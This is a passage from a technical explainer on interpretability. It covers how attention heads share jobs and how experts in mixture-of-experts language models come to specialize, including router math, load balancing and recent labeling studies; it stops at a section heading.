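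The 90% figure is less certain than this example, because the autoencoder's features are only candidates, and some that look unrelated may share a more abstract pattern that the researchers missed. Conversely, a head can appear to have one job if researchers study it on only a narrow set of texts. Tools such as Anthropic's *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) help researchers study how a head behaves across many kinds of text.

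In a toy experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, a shortage of heads produced this kind of sharing. The researchers generated target outputs with five fixed heads, each attending to few tokens, and trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce those outputs. The trained heads shared the work of the original five in arrangements that strongly resembled those in the toy model of superposition.

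Several heads can also share one job. In the small network studied in *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, different heads handled different important tokens, and only their combined output gave the correct answer.

If attention heads each do several jobs and share those jobs with other heads, smaller units might be easier to understand. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacements for the attention layers of two language models. Each replacement has thousands of small units that can each write in only one direction, and it uses only the most active units for each token.

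| Model | Original heads per layer | Units per layer | Units active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

About a quarter of the units corresponded to computations spread over several original heads. One unit, which predicts "you" when that word fits a sequence from earlier in the text, was split almost equally between two heads in the same layer of Pythia.

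Some units had quite precise roles. For the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama helped move the first number to the end of the prompt. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 was the only number all three responded to.

He and colleagues used automated scoring to compare how easy the units and ordinary sparse autoencoder features were to explain. In 24 comparisons on Pythia, the units scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. As with an autoencoder's dictionary, the researchers chose the number of units, so having 500 units per head in Pythia doesn't mean each head does 500 jobs. The units are also not fully separate, since groups of them share the weights that determine where they attend.

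Researchers can also make the original heads more selective. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a penalty on the number of positions its heads attend to. Each head then attended only to specific tokens, and the model's performance stayed close to the original. The heads therefore didn't need to attend as widely as they had, but a head that attends to fewer tokens may still have more than one job.

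### Does scarcity cause heads to specialize?

To find out whether scarcity causes specialization, researchers would have to change one scarce resource at a time and measure what the heads do. The available experiments do only part of this.

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) trained small language models with 4 to 16 heads and a fixed total width of 512 dimensions. They measured specialization as 1 minus the average similarity between the heads' attention patterns. This score rose from 0.42 with 4 heads to 0.85 with 16, while the loss fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80.

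But the heads also shrank from 128 dimensions to 32, so the result could come from having more heads or from making each one smaller. Unlike a standard transformer, the architecture also restricts how heads exchange information. The score measures where heads attend, not what they contribute. The attention patterns became more concentrated as the number of heads grew, and concentrated patterns tend to overlap less even if the heads do similar work.

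*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) separately varied the number of heads (1 to 8) and their width (8 to 64) in a type of attention without softmax. The number of heads times the square of their width explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the error, while the number of heads alone explained only about 20%. For example, four heads of width 16 should perform about as well as one head of width 32. The experiment measured performance rather than specialization.

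None of these experiments isolates scarcity as the cause of specialization. A better test would train some standard transformers with different numbers of heads of the same width, and others with the same number of heads of different widths. Changing the number or width of heads also changes the layer's total size, so the test would need further models to control for that. Ablating each head and measuring the effect on a range of sub-tasks would show whether the heads had become more specialized.

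The evidence so far suggests that having too few heads makes them share jobs. Having more heads may help them specialize, since some heads in Sagitova and colleagues' model moved further from the average when the model had more heads. A shortage of dimensions could still encourage heads to divide the work, as in Adler's construction, but nobody has shown that this is why heads specialize in trained language models.

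## What makes the experts in a mixture-of-experts model differ from one another?

Every attention head in a layer processes every token, but an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it. The experts in a layer normally have the same architecture and start with different random weights. Any division of labor between them has to develop during training and depends on how the router and experts learn together.

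### From router scores to the layer's output

Let *x* be the residual stream at one token position. In the standard layer, as Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) describe it in *Switch Transformers*, the router has a list of weights *r*ᵢ for each expert and gives expert *i* the score *s*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ · *x*. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The layer runs only the *k* experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

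*y* = Σ *p*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the *k* chosen experts

For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With *k* = 2, the output is 0.64 *E*₁(*x*) + 0.24 *E*₂(*x*), and the other two experts compute nothing. Some versions rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. These weights multiply the experts' outputs, so small changes to the router affect the loss, which lets training adjust the router along with the experts.

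The scarce resource in this layer is the number of parameters used per token, which depends on *k* and the size of each expert. The number of stored parameters is much less limited, since adding experts adds little computation. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) trained language models with 4 to 4,096 experts, using four per token. The largest had a perplexity 24% lower than models that did about the same amount of computation but had no unused experts. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 8 equally likely tokens.

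A model that uses only a small share of its expert parameters on each token can perform almost as well as one that uses them all. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a small model that used 0.24 billion of its 1.89 billion expert parameters on each token and reached a loss of 1.808. A dense model that used all 1.89 billion on every token reached 1.806. Such a close match is only possible if the experts differ and the router finds suitable ones for each token.

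### Cooperation and competition

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, showed that whether experts divide up the data depends on which error training minimizes. Let *d* be the correct output for an example, *o*ᵢ the output of expert *i*, and *p*ᵢ its weight from the router. Earlier systems minimized the error of the blended output:

*E* = |*d* − Σ *p*ᵢ*o*ᵢ|²

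When experts are trained on the error of their blended output, each one learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, so many experts end up working on every example. In his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*, Hinton points out that this can even move an expert away from the right answer. Suppose the correct output is 10, and two equally weighted experts output 11 and 7. Their average is 9, which is too low, so training raises both outputs, including the 11, which is already too high.

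Jacobs and colleagues instead used an error that compares each expert with the correct output separately:

*E* = −log Σ *p*ᵢ exp(−|*d* − *o*ᵢ|²/2)

To see what this does, we need its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as an expert's output changes. Training moves each output in the direction that lowers the error, which for this formula means moving it by an amount proportional to

*h*ᵢ (*d* − *o*ᵢ), where *h*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(−|*d* − *o*ᵢ|²/2) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ exp(−|*d* − *o*ⱼ|²/2)

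The factor *h*ᵢ is expert *i*'s share of the credit for the example. Above, the shares are 0.98 for the expert that outputs 11 and 0.02 for the one that outputs 7. The table shows how strongly each of three errors would push each output.

| Error that training minimizes | Push on the output of 11 | Push on the output of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the blend | +1 | +1 |
| Weighted average of the separate squared errors | −1 | +3 |
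| Competitive error | −0.98 | +0.05 |

Jacobs and colleagues report that the error in the second row also works in practice, but early in training it adjusts the best expert most slowly. The competitive error leaves the worse expert almost unchanged, so that expert's weights remain available for other examples.

The router learns from the same error. The error's gradient with respect to expert *i*'s score is *p*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ, so training raises the score when the expert's share of the credit is larger than its current weight. In the example, the better expert has a weight of 0.5 and a share of 0.98. Its weight will grow on similar inputs, which increases its share of the credit and makes it learn even more from them. Small initial differences between experts thus grow into a division of the data. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) reports that by the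 end of training, the router nearly always gives one expert a weight close to 1.

Jacobs and colleagues observed this specialization in experts trained on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. The vowels formed two overlapping pairs, and each expert could separate classes only with a straight line. At first, all the experts moved toward the same compromise line. Once some experts got more of their error from one pair than from the other, their lines began to diverge, and each expert ended up handling a single pair.

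The division also depends on what information the router receives. Nowlan and Hinton trained experts on ten vowels. When the router received the sound frequencies, the experts tended to divide the vowels by tongue position. When it received the speaker's identity instead, they divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children.

Mixture-of-experts language models don't use the competitive error. Their loss depends only on the model's final prediction, so an expert has no correct output of its own. Choosing only the top *k* experts for each token has some of the same effect as the competitive error, because the other experts aren't adjusted to fit that token. The model blends the chosen experts' outputs, so they can still learn to correct one another's errors, except in a Switch Transformer, where *k* is 1.

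### Why a few experts can take over

Competition can leave most experts unused. In all of Jacobs and colleagues' runs with four or eight experts, only two or three experts kept a weight noticeably above zero. Nowlan and Hinton also ended up with many unused experts but considered this partly an advantage, because dropping surplus parameters helped the system generalize. In a language model with hundreds of experts per layer, leaving most experts unused would waste most of the stored parameters.

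Shazeer and colleagues describe a feedback loop known as routing collapse. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on gets more training, which makes its output more useful, so the router picks it more often. Experts that receive few tokens remain poorly trained, so the router keeps sending them few. Uneven loads also slow down training, because developers usually spread the experts over many devices, and the other devices have to wait for the busiest one.

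Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, had to guard against collapse even in toy networks with only two or three experts. But collapse isn't inevitable. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) describes two versions of the Switch Transformer that had an imbalance of only about 10% without load balancing. With balancing, the imbalance fell below 0.4%. The paper concludes that routing was essentially random in both cases, so evenly loaded experts have not necessarily learned different things.

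### How the balancing loss works

The most common remedy is to add a term to the loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts. In the version from Fedus and colleagues, which many later models adopted, this term is

*αN* Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that the router sends to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability it gives that expert. The number *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

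Suppose a layer has four experts and *k* = 1. One expert gets 70% of the tokens and the others get 10% each, and the average probabilities match these shares. Then

*N* Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ = 4 × (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 2.08

With equal shares, it is 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1. Fedus and colleagues set *α* to 0.01, so the uneven layer adds 0.0208 to the loss and the even one adds 0.01.

The formula contains both *f*ᵢ and *P*ᵢ because *f*ᵢ is a count. A tiny change in the router's weights usually changes no token's choice of expert, so, as *Skywork-MoE* (2024) explains, training cannot get a gradient from the count alone. The average probability *P*ᵢ changes smoothly, and the formula's gradient with respect to it is *αNf*ᵢ, which is 0.028 for the busy expert in the example and 0.004 for each of the others. Training therefore pushes down the busy expert's probability seven times as hard as each of the others', and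 since the probabilities must add up to 1, the other experts gain what it loses.

Balancing gives every expert enough tokens to learn from, which it needs in order to specialize. However, the formula doesn't depend on which tokens each expert gets. A router that distributed tokens at random would score 1, the same as one that gave each expert a distinct subject.

### How balancing can prevent specialization

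A more serious problem arises when training software calculates the balancing loss over too little text. Developers split each training batch into micro-batches on different devices, and a micro-batch often contains only a few sequences from one domain, such as computer code. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most training software calculated the loss separately for each micro-batch.

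If four experts each handle one of four equally common domains, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens over the whole batch, so the sum term is 1, its value for perfect balance. In a micro-batch of only code, the code expert gets every token. If the router is certain of its choice, the sum term is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, the worst possible value. The penalty then pushes the router to spread code evenly over all four experts.

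Qiu and colleagues added a step that shares the counts *f*ᵢ between devices, so the loss covers the whole batch. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 7.383 when they balanced over 2 sequences to 7.198 when they balanced over 512. It also fell in models with 15 and 43 billion parameters.

The experts also became more specialized. Under micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, whereas many exceeded 0.2 on mathematics under whole-batch balancing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on these frequencies, which measure which experts receive tokens but not what the experts do with them.

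A larger batch contains more tokens as well as more varied ones, so the improvement could have come from more precise counts. To check, Qiu and colleagues calculated *f*ᵢ from a random sample of the whole batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch (8.038) and better than with an ordinary micro-batch (8.167). The improvement therefore came from the variety of the tokens. Keeping ordinary micro-batches but weakening the penalty lowered perplexity only to 8.154.

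Switching to whole-batch balancing after a tenth of training undid only part of the damage. The final perplexity was 7.283, about halfway between the results of using each method throughout. This fits earlier findings that routing choices settle early in training.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that balancing over small batches also encourages the router to give each expert a mixture of unrelated inputs. If tokens from one domain have to go to many experts, each expert has to handle parts of many domains.

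### What the router learns to ignore

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a mathematical explanation. They write each token's representation as *x* = *μ* + *ξ*, where *μ* is the same for all tokens and *ξ* varies from token to token but averages to zero. Expert *i*'s score is then *r*ᵢ · *μ* + *r*ᵢ · *ξ*. If all scores are close to zero, the softmax is nearly linear:

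*p*ᵢ ≈ (1 + *s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / *N*

where *s̄* is the average score over the experts. Averaging over the tokens removes *ξ*, so *P*ᵢ depends only on how much *r*ᵢ · *μ* differs from its average over the experts. For every *P*ᵢ to equal 1/*N*, *r*ᵢ · *μ* must be the same for every expert. The shared direction then raises all the scores equally and has no influence on which experts the router picks.

The proof assumes that the scores are small and that the router is trained only for balance. It also replaces the usual balancing loss with the squared distance between the average probabilities and 1/*N*. In a real model, the router is also trained to help predict text, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect training to weaken the router's response to the shared direction rather than remove it.

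Measurements on finished models are consistent with this, but they don't isolate the cause. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has a balancing loss, token representations become more alike in deeper layers and the router responds less to what they share. The router in Trinity Mini, a model balanced without an added loss, doesn't show this suppression. But Trinity Mini's developers also used a different optimizer (the rule that converts gradients into weight changes), and its token representations don't become more alike in deeper layers, so its router may have had less to suppress.

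Ignoring what all text has in common doesn't harm specialization, since that information can't distinguish one token from another. It may even help by keeping the router's choices varied. But the tokens in a micro-batch of code also have in common that they are code, and a router that learns to ignore this can't send code to a code expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this might explain Qiu and colleagues' results. They add that the shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, which makes it harder for the router to find informative directions.

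### Balancing without an added loss

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, balance the load across experts without adding a term to the loss. They give each expert an adjustable bias, and the router picks the experts whose score plus bias is highest. After each batch, an expert's bias rises by 0.001 if it received fewer tokens than average and falls by 0.001 if it received more. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, and the original scores still determine how much each chosen expert contributes to the output.

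For instance, suppose a token's scores for two experts are 0.50 and 0.47, and the layer picks only one of them. If the first expert stays overloaded and the second stays underused, the gap between their biases grows by 0.002 per batch, and the token switches to the second expert after 16 batches. The method still overrides the router's scores, but it doesn't train the router to change them.

In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than average with a balancing loss and 4% more with biases. Perplexity was slightly lower with biases, at 9.50 compared with 9.56. But biases don't solve the problem of small batches. Qiu and colleagues tried both methods on their 3.4-billion-parameter model, with a shorter training run than in their main comparison.

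| Sequences over which the load is balanced | Perplexity with a balancing loss | Perplexity with biases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.167 | 8.521 |
| 512 | 8.038 | 8.080 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the models also differed in how they turned scores into weights. But the amount of text over which developers balance the load seems to matter more than the method they use. A very strict rule over a small batch can prevent specialization whether or not the rule is part of the loss.

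Another option is to let each expert pick a fixed number of tokens, which balances the load perfectly. But whether an expert picks a token then depends on later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculate that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts, of which each token uses two on average, this could leak 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token.

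### Smaller experts and shared experts

If a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each must handle many kinds of token. Dai and colleagues therefore split each expert into several smaller ones and increased the number of experts used per token by the same factor. This leaves both the stored parameters and the parameters used per token unchanged, but allows many more combinations of experts. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of 64 allows about 4.4 billion. Performance kept improving as they made the experts smaller.

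Dai and colleagues also made one expert process every token. Processing any token takes some common knowledge, such as basic grammar, and without a shared expert, several experts may learn it separately. When they switched off the shared expert in the trained model and let the router pick one more expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. The other experts couldn't replace it, but this doesn't prove that the shared expert made them more specialized, because removing any component that a model has always relied on is likely to do damage.

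Dai and colleagues also tested the other experts more directly. For each token, they blocked some of the experts with the highest probabilities, so that the router had to choose from the rest. The loss rose more than it did in a conventional model that had larger experts and the same loss before the blocking. This suggests that the small experts duplicate one another less, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of their size from that of the shared expert.

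They also loosened the balancing rule. Because training depends more on balancing load across devices than across experts, they proposed a weak penalty for uneven load across individual experts and a stronger one for uneven load across devices, each of which holds a group of experts. The router can then use the experts within a group unevenly.

### Starting from copies of a dense model

Developers sometimes save computation by copying a trained dense model's feed-forward layer into every expert, a method called sparse upcycling. If the copies are exact, all the experts initially produce the same output for a given token, so none is a better choice than another. They can become different only by training on different tokens.

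Upcycling could leave experts more alike than random starting weights would, but the evidence is thin. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick say upcycling probably explains why the experts in Mistral's Mixtral model show little specialization. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to micro-batch balancing. Mixtral also has only eight large experts per layer, and Dai and colleagues' account implies that this alone would make each expert cover a wide range of text. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one of the three respects.

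## What do the experts in language models specialize in?

An expert could specialize in a subject (such as law), a type of word, a step in a computation, or something that matches no human category. Researchers have found some evidence for each in open models, and several have drawn conclusions that seem incompatible.

### Subjects and words

The evidence is mixed on whether experts specialize by topic, with one handling biology, another law and another computer code. In 2024, Mistral's researchers found little connection between the topic of a text and the experts Mixtral used to process it. Routing seemed to follow syntax more closely. In the same year, OLMoE's developers reported that texts from different domains used markedly different experts in their open model, which uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for each token.

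Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of all tokens. The ratios clustered around 1, the value expected if the source made no difference to routing, although some experts received far more than the expected share of tokens from sources such as GitHub or arXiv. If each source had its own experts, most ratios would have been near 0 and a few would have been very high.

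The 2024 paper on OpenMoE, another open model, argued that routing depends mostly on the token itself, whatever its context. We can test this by predicting routing from the token alone. Such predictions are usually measured by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found) and is 1 only if both are perfect. When Lasy and colleagues predicted routing from a list of the tokens that usually go to each expert, F1 was 0.56 in a late layer of OLMoE but only 0.30 in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b. Predictions from sparse autoencoder features, which also reflect context, scored 0.74 and 0.73, respectively.

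How much context matters also depends on the layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" in everyday text and in computer code. The first layer of gpt-oss-20b used mostly the same experts for both, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

### One narrow task per expert

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They had found that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense networks, which suggested that a whole expert might have a task that could be described in one sentence. To test this, they had a language model label every expert in 14 layers of three models: OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B and Qwen3-30B.

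They first needed passages in which each expert was clearly active. A high router weight isn't enough, because an expert can receive a token and still output almost nothing. They therefore measured

*p*ᵢ |*E*ᵢ(*x*)|

which is the length of the vector that expert *i* adds to the residual stream. They ran 2 million tokens through each model in sequences of 32, scored each sequence by its strongest token, and kept the 40 highest-scoring sequences for each expert.

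A language model read 20 of these sequences, along with the tokens that the expert promoted most, and wrote a one-sentence label. In a separate step, the same model received the label, 10 of the remaining sequences and 10 sequences from other experts in the same layer, and judged which sequences fit the label. Most experts scored above 0.8. Qwen3, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, had the highest average, and its experts often scored above 0.9.

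Some of the labels are very specific. One expert in an early layer of OLMoE completes chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine", and another, in layer 14, continues text about the rules of role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

Other labels were too narrow. The language model labeled one OLMoE expert as predicting verbs of achievement after words such as "can" or "to". The scorer's matches for this label were all correct, but it found only one in ten of the expert's sequences, for an F1 score of 0.18. The label reflected a few striking examples, but the expert also responded to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

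Herbst and colleagues then checked whether experts affect the output as their labels imply. They chose 30 OLMoE experts at random from three layers and generated 20 test sentences for each from its label alone. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert being tested should become active at the second "the" and promote "room". They calculated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the target word's score. In most cases, the labeled expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. When the sentences were written for other experts, the router did not select it in 80% of cases.

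These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. OLMoE uses only eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert and its contribution was positive. The average OLMoE expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens, so 80% on the control sentences is unremarkable by itself. The contrast with the matching sentences, where the router consistently selected the expert, is stronger evidence. The test measures only direct effects on the output, so it doesn't show what the model would do without the expert.

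### What an expert receives and what it promotes

An expert's job can look very different depending on whether we judge it by its input or its output. Herbst and colleagues sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and compared each expert's mix of clusters with the average for its layer. They scored the difference from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap), once for the tokens the expert receives and once for the tokens it promotes. With 5,000 clusters, three experts scored as follows.

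| OLMoE expert | Tokens it receives | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The bracket expert receives nearly the same mix of tokens as the average expert but promotes a narrow set, so anyone who examined only its input would take it for a generalist. The expert for names, by contrast, receives distinctive word fragments but promotes quite varied ones.

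The output scores in OLMoE's late layers were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. However, splitting a cluster can never lower this kind of score, so part of the increase is automatic.

### A bundle of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert specializes in a collection of largely unrelated features. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so every expert has to handle many of them. Whether those handled by the same expert are similar is still an open question.

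To find out, they used sparse autoencoders to identify features in the residual stream. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would lower an expert's score relative to the cutoff for selection. For each expert, they took the 20 features that contributed most to its selection. They then had a language model describe these features and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

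If an expert had a single subject, all 20 features would fall into one cluster. If the features were a random assortment, they would fall into about

50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. The features of an expert are therefore more alike than a random selection but far from a single subject. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to code and scientific notation, to the endings of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes.

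The exact numbers depend on the method. A broad subject like medicine could easily span several of the 50 clusters, so even an expert that specializes in medicine might not score 1. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert, so experts that share a subject would each get only some of its features. The count also treats all 20 features equally, even if one accounts for most of what the expert does.

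They give two reasons why unrelated features might end up in the same expert. The first is interference, as in the toy model of superposition. Features for diseases and for diodes are rarely active on the same token, so they can share an expert's neurons with fewer errors than features for diseases and for anatomy can.

The second reason is load balancing over small batches, but it is unclear how far this applies to the two models. OLMoE was trained on batches of 4 million tokens, but the effect depends on how much text was used each time the balancing loss was calculated. OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size for gpt-oss. Lasy and colleagues did not train models to test either reason.

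### Why the same method scores 0.8 and 0.3

Lasy and colleagues turned their analysis into a labeling method, RouterInterp. For each expert, a language model reads examples of 45 features, including cases where the feature is present but the router doesn't choose the expert, and writes an explanation. Another language model uses the explanation to predict when the expert will run. The researchers scored other methods in the same way.

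| Basis of the explanation | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The method of Herbst and colleagues scores 0.31 on OLMoE in the test by Lasy and colleagues, although most of its labels for that model scored above 0.8 in its creators' own test. One reason is that the tests used different mixes of examples. Half the examples in the test by Herbst and colleagues were positive, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 score of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative examples, so the same strategy would give 0.26. Lasy and colleagues also used stricter scoring instructions.

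The choice of positive examples probably matters more. Herbst and colleagues took them from the 40 sequences, out of about 62,500, that the expert responded to most strongly, while Lasy and colleagues sampled from everything the router sent to the expert. An average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of all tokens, or about 250,000 of the 2 million, so a label can fit its strongest responses but not most of the tokens it processes.

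For example, if load balancing works even roughly, the role-playing expert has to process a substantial share of all text. Games can't make up that much of it, so the expert must also do something with other tokens, even if its output for them is small.

RouterInterp's explanations are better but far from complete. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47, so more than half of the positive predictions were wrong. The automatic scorer seems adequate. On 150 examples that two people also judged, it agreed with people 86% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

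### Paths through several layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, agree that single experts mix unrelated concepts but argue that sequences of experts do not. Their argument begins with what a router can read. The score of expert *i* is *r*ᵢ · *x*, so any part of *x* that is perpendicular to all the *r*ᵢ has no effect on the scores. They split the residual stream accordingly:

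*x* = *x*(visible) + *x*(blind)

The visible part lies in the space spanned by the *r*ᵢ, and the blind part is everything else. Gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer, so its router can use at most 32 of the residual stream's 2,880 dimensions.

Ye and colleagues trained probes on each part in six models. The visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The blind part predicted the next layer's top expert 65–75% of the time. Successive routers therefore use different information, and each layer sorts tokens differently. The blind part also predicted the current layer's top expert about 67% of the time, even though it cannot influence which expert that layer's router selects.

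The blind part also contained most of the information about language, token identity and position, especially in middle layers. This may be partly because the blind part is much larger, with 89 times as many dimensions as the visible part in gpt-oss-20b.

If each layer sorts tokens differently, several coarse divisions could combine into a fine one. Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b, recorded each token's top expert in nine middle layers, and grouped tokens with identical paths through these experts. One group consisted of English and Chinese words for exhibitions. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they appeared in a time of day, introduced a list or marked a type in Python code.

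However, 32 experts in each of nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths, and two tokens share a path only if they go to the same expert in every layer. Groups that narrow would tend to be coherent under almost any sensible way of sorting. Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters in each layer using only the visible part, only the blind part or the whole stream, and then grouped tokens that matched in all nine layers. At least 95% of the sampled groups were interpretable in all three cases.

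In samples of ten tokens from a group, the groups based on the blind part averaged 1.1 different tokens, so they were mostly repetitions of one word. Those based on the visible part averaged 4.3. Unlike the blind part, the information visible to the router therefore groups different words with a similar role. The analysis covers only the top expert in each layer, although gpt-oss-20b uses four per token. Coherent paths also do not necessarily have much influence on the output. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports that forcing tokens along the path for a topic left the generated text largely unchanged.

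### Routing as a mirror of the hidden state

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute specialization to the hidden state, which is the content of the residual stream at a token position. If two tokens have hidden states *x* and *x*′, expert *i*'s scores for them differ by *r*ᵢ · (*x* − *x*′), where *r*ᵢ is the router's weight vector for that expert. Similar hidden states therefore get similar scores and usually the same experts. Very different hidden states can also get the same experts, because they may differ in directions that don't affect the router's scores. Measurements on five models showed both patterns.

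On this view, mathematical and ordinary web texts use different experts because their hidden states differ, which the researchers confirmed for whole datasets. At a finer level, expert use often did not match human categories. The researchers took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and examined which experts processed them in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. They measured the overlap between two solutions by dividing the number of experts the two sets shared by the total number of distinct experts in them. Two sets of 20 experts that share 15, for instance, have an overlap of 15/25, or 60%.

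The experts used for two solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60% when different models wrote them. The overlap was about the same when one model wrote solutions to two different problems, and much higher when one model wrote two solutions to the same problem. The way a model writes thus seems to affect routing about as much as the problem does. But all the problems were mathematical, so we can't tell from this result whether mathematical and legal text use different experts.

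Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that routing can change once a model starts generating text. In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. The routing patterns diverged as it generated its answer to the question. The researchers then kept only the 12 most used of the 32 experts in the last two layers. This raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on the model's answers. They suspect that the hidden states in these layers mainly encode the standard opening of gpt-oss-20b's answers, since removing the formatting that marks a conversation reduced the effect.

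The geometric account explains how a router chooses experts, and it is compatible with claims about what those experts do. Two hidden states might be similar because their tokens concern the same subject, have the same grammatical role or lead to the same next word. Training also shapes the hidden states and the experts together, so the geometry isn't an independent cause of the division of labor.

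### A core that every subject uses

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report that a few experts dominate in every subject. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains and averaged the router's probabilities for each expert in each domain. They then looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains and whose rank was high and stable.

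In the highlighted layers of three models, this "standing committee" had two to five members. Two of OLMoE's 64 experts received 30% of the total router weight in one middle layer, and four of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 64 received 70.5% in a late layer. The sets of top experts for different domains overlapped by about 87% on average. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts, but a standing committee still formed among its other experts.

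The main weakness of this evidence is that Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question, unless they state otherwise. In a multiple-choice test, the model is probably preparing to name an answer at that token, whatever the subject. Routing could therefore overlap heavily there and still differ considerably between the body of a biology question and that of a law question. A core that received 70% of the weight on all text would also be hard to reconcile with load balancing.

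Wang, Xu and colleagues looked at other tokens in a case study of OLMoE and Qwen3. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to members of the committee across domains, while technical terms spread over many experts. This suggests that the committee handles the structure of a question and other experts supply specialized knowledge.

They also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than a third. They did not compare this with blocking other experts, either random ones or ones used equally often, so although the model clearly depends on the committee, the drop doesn't show what the committee does.

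### How far the findings conflict

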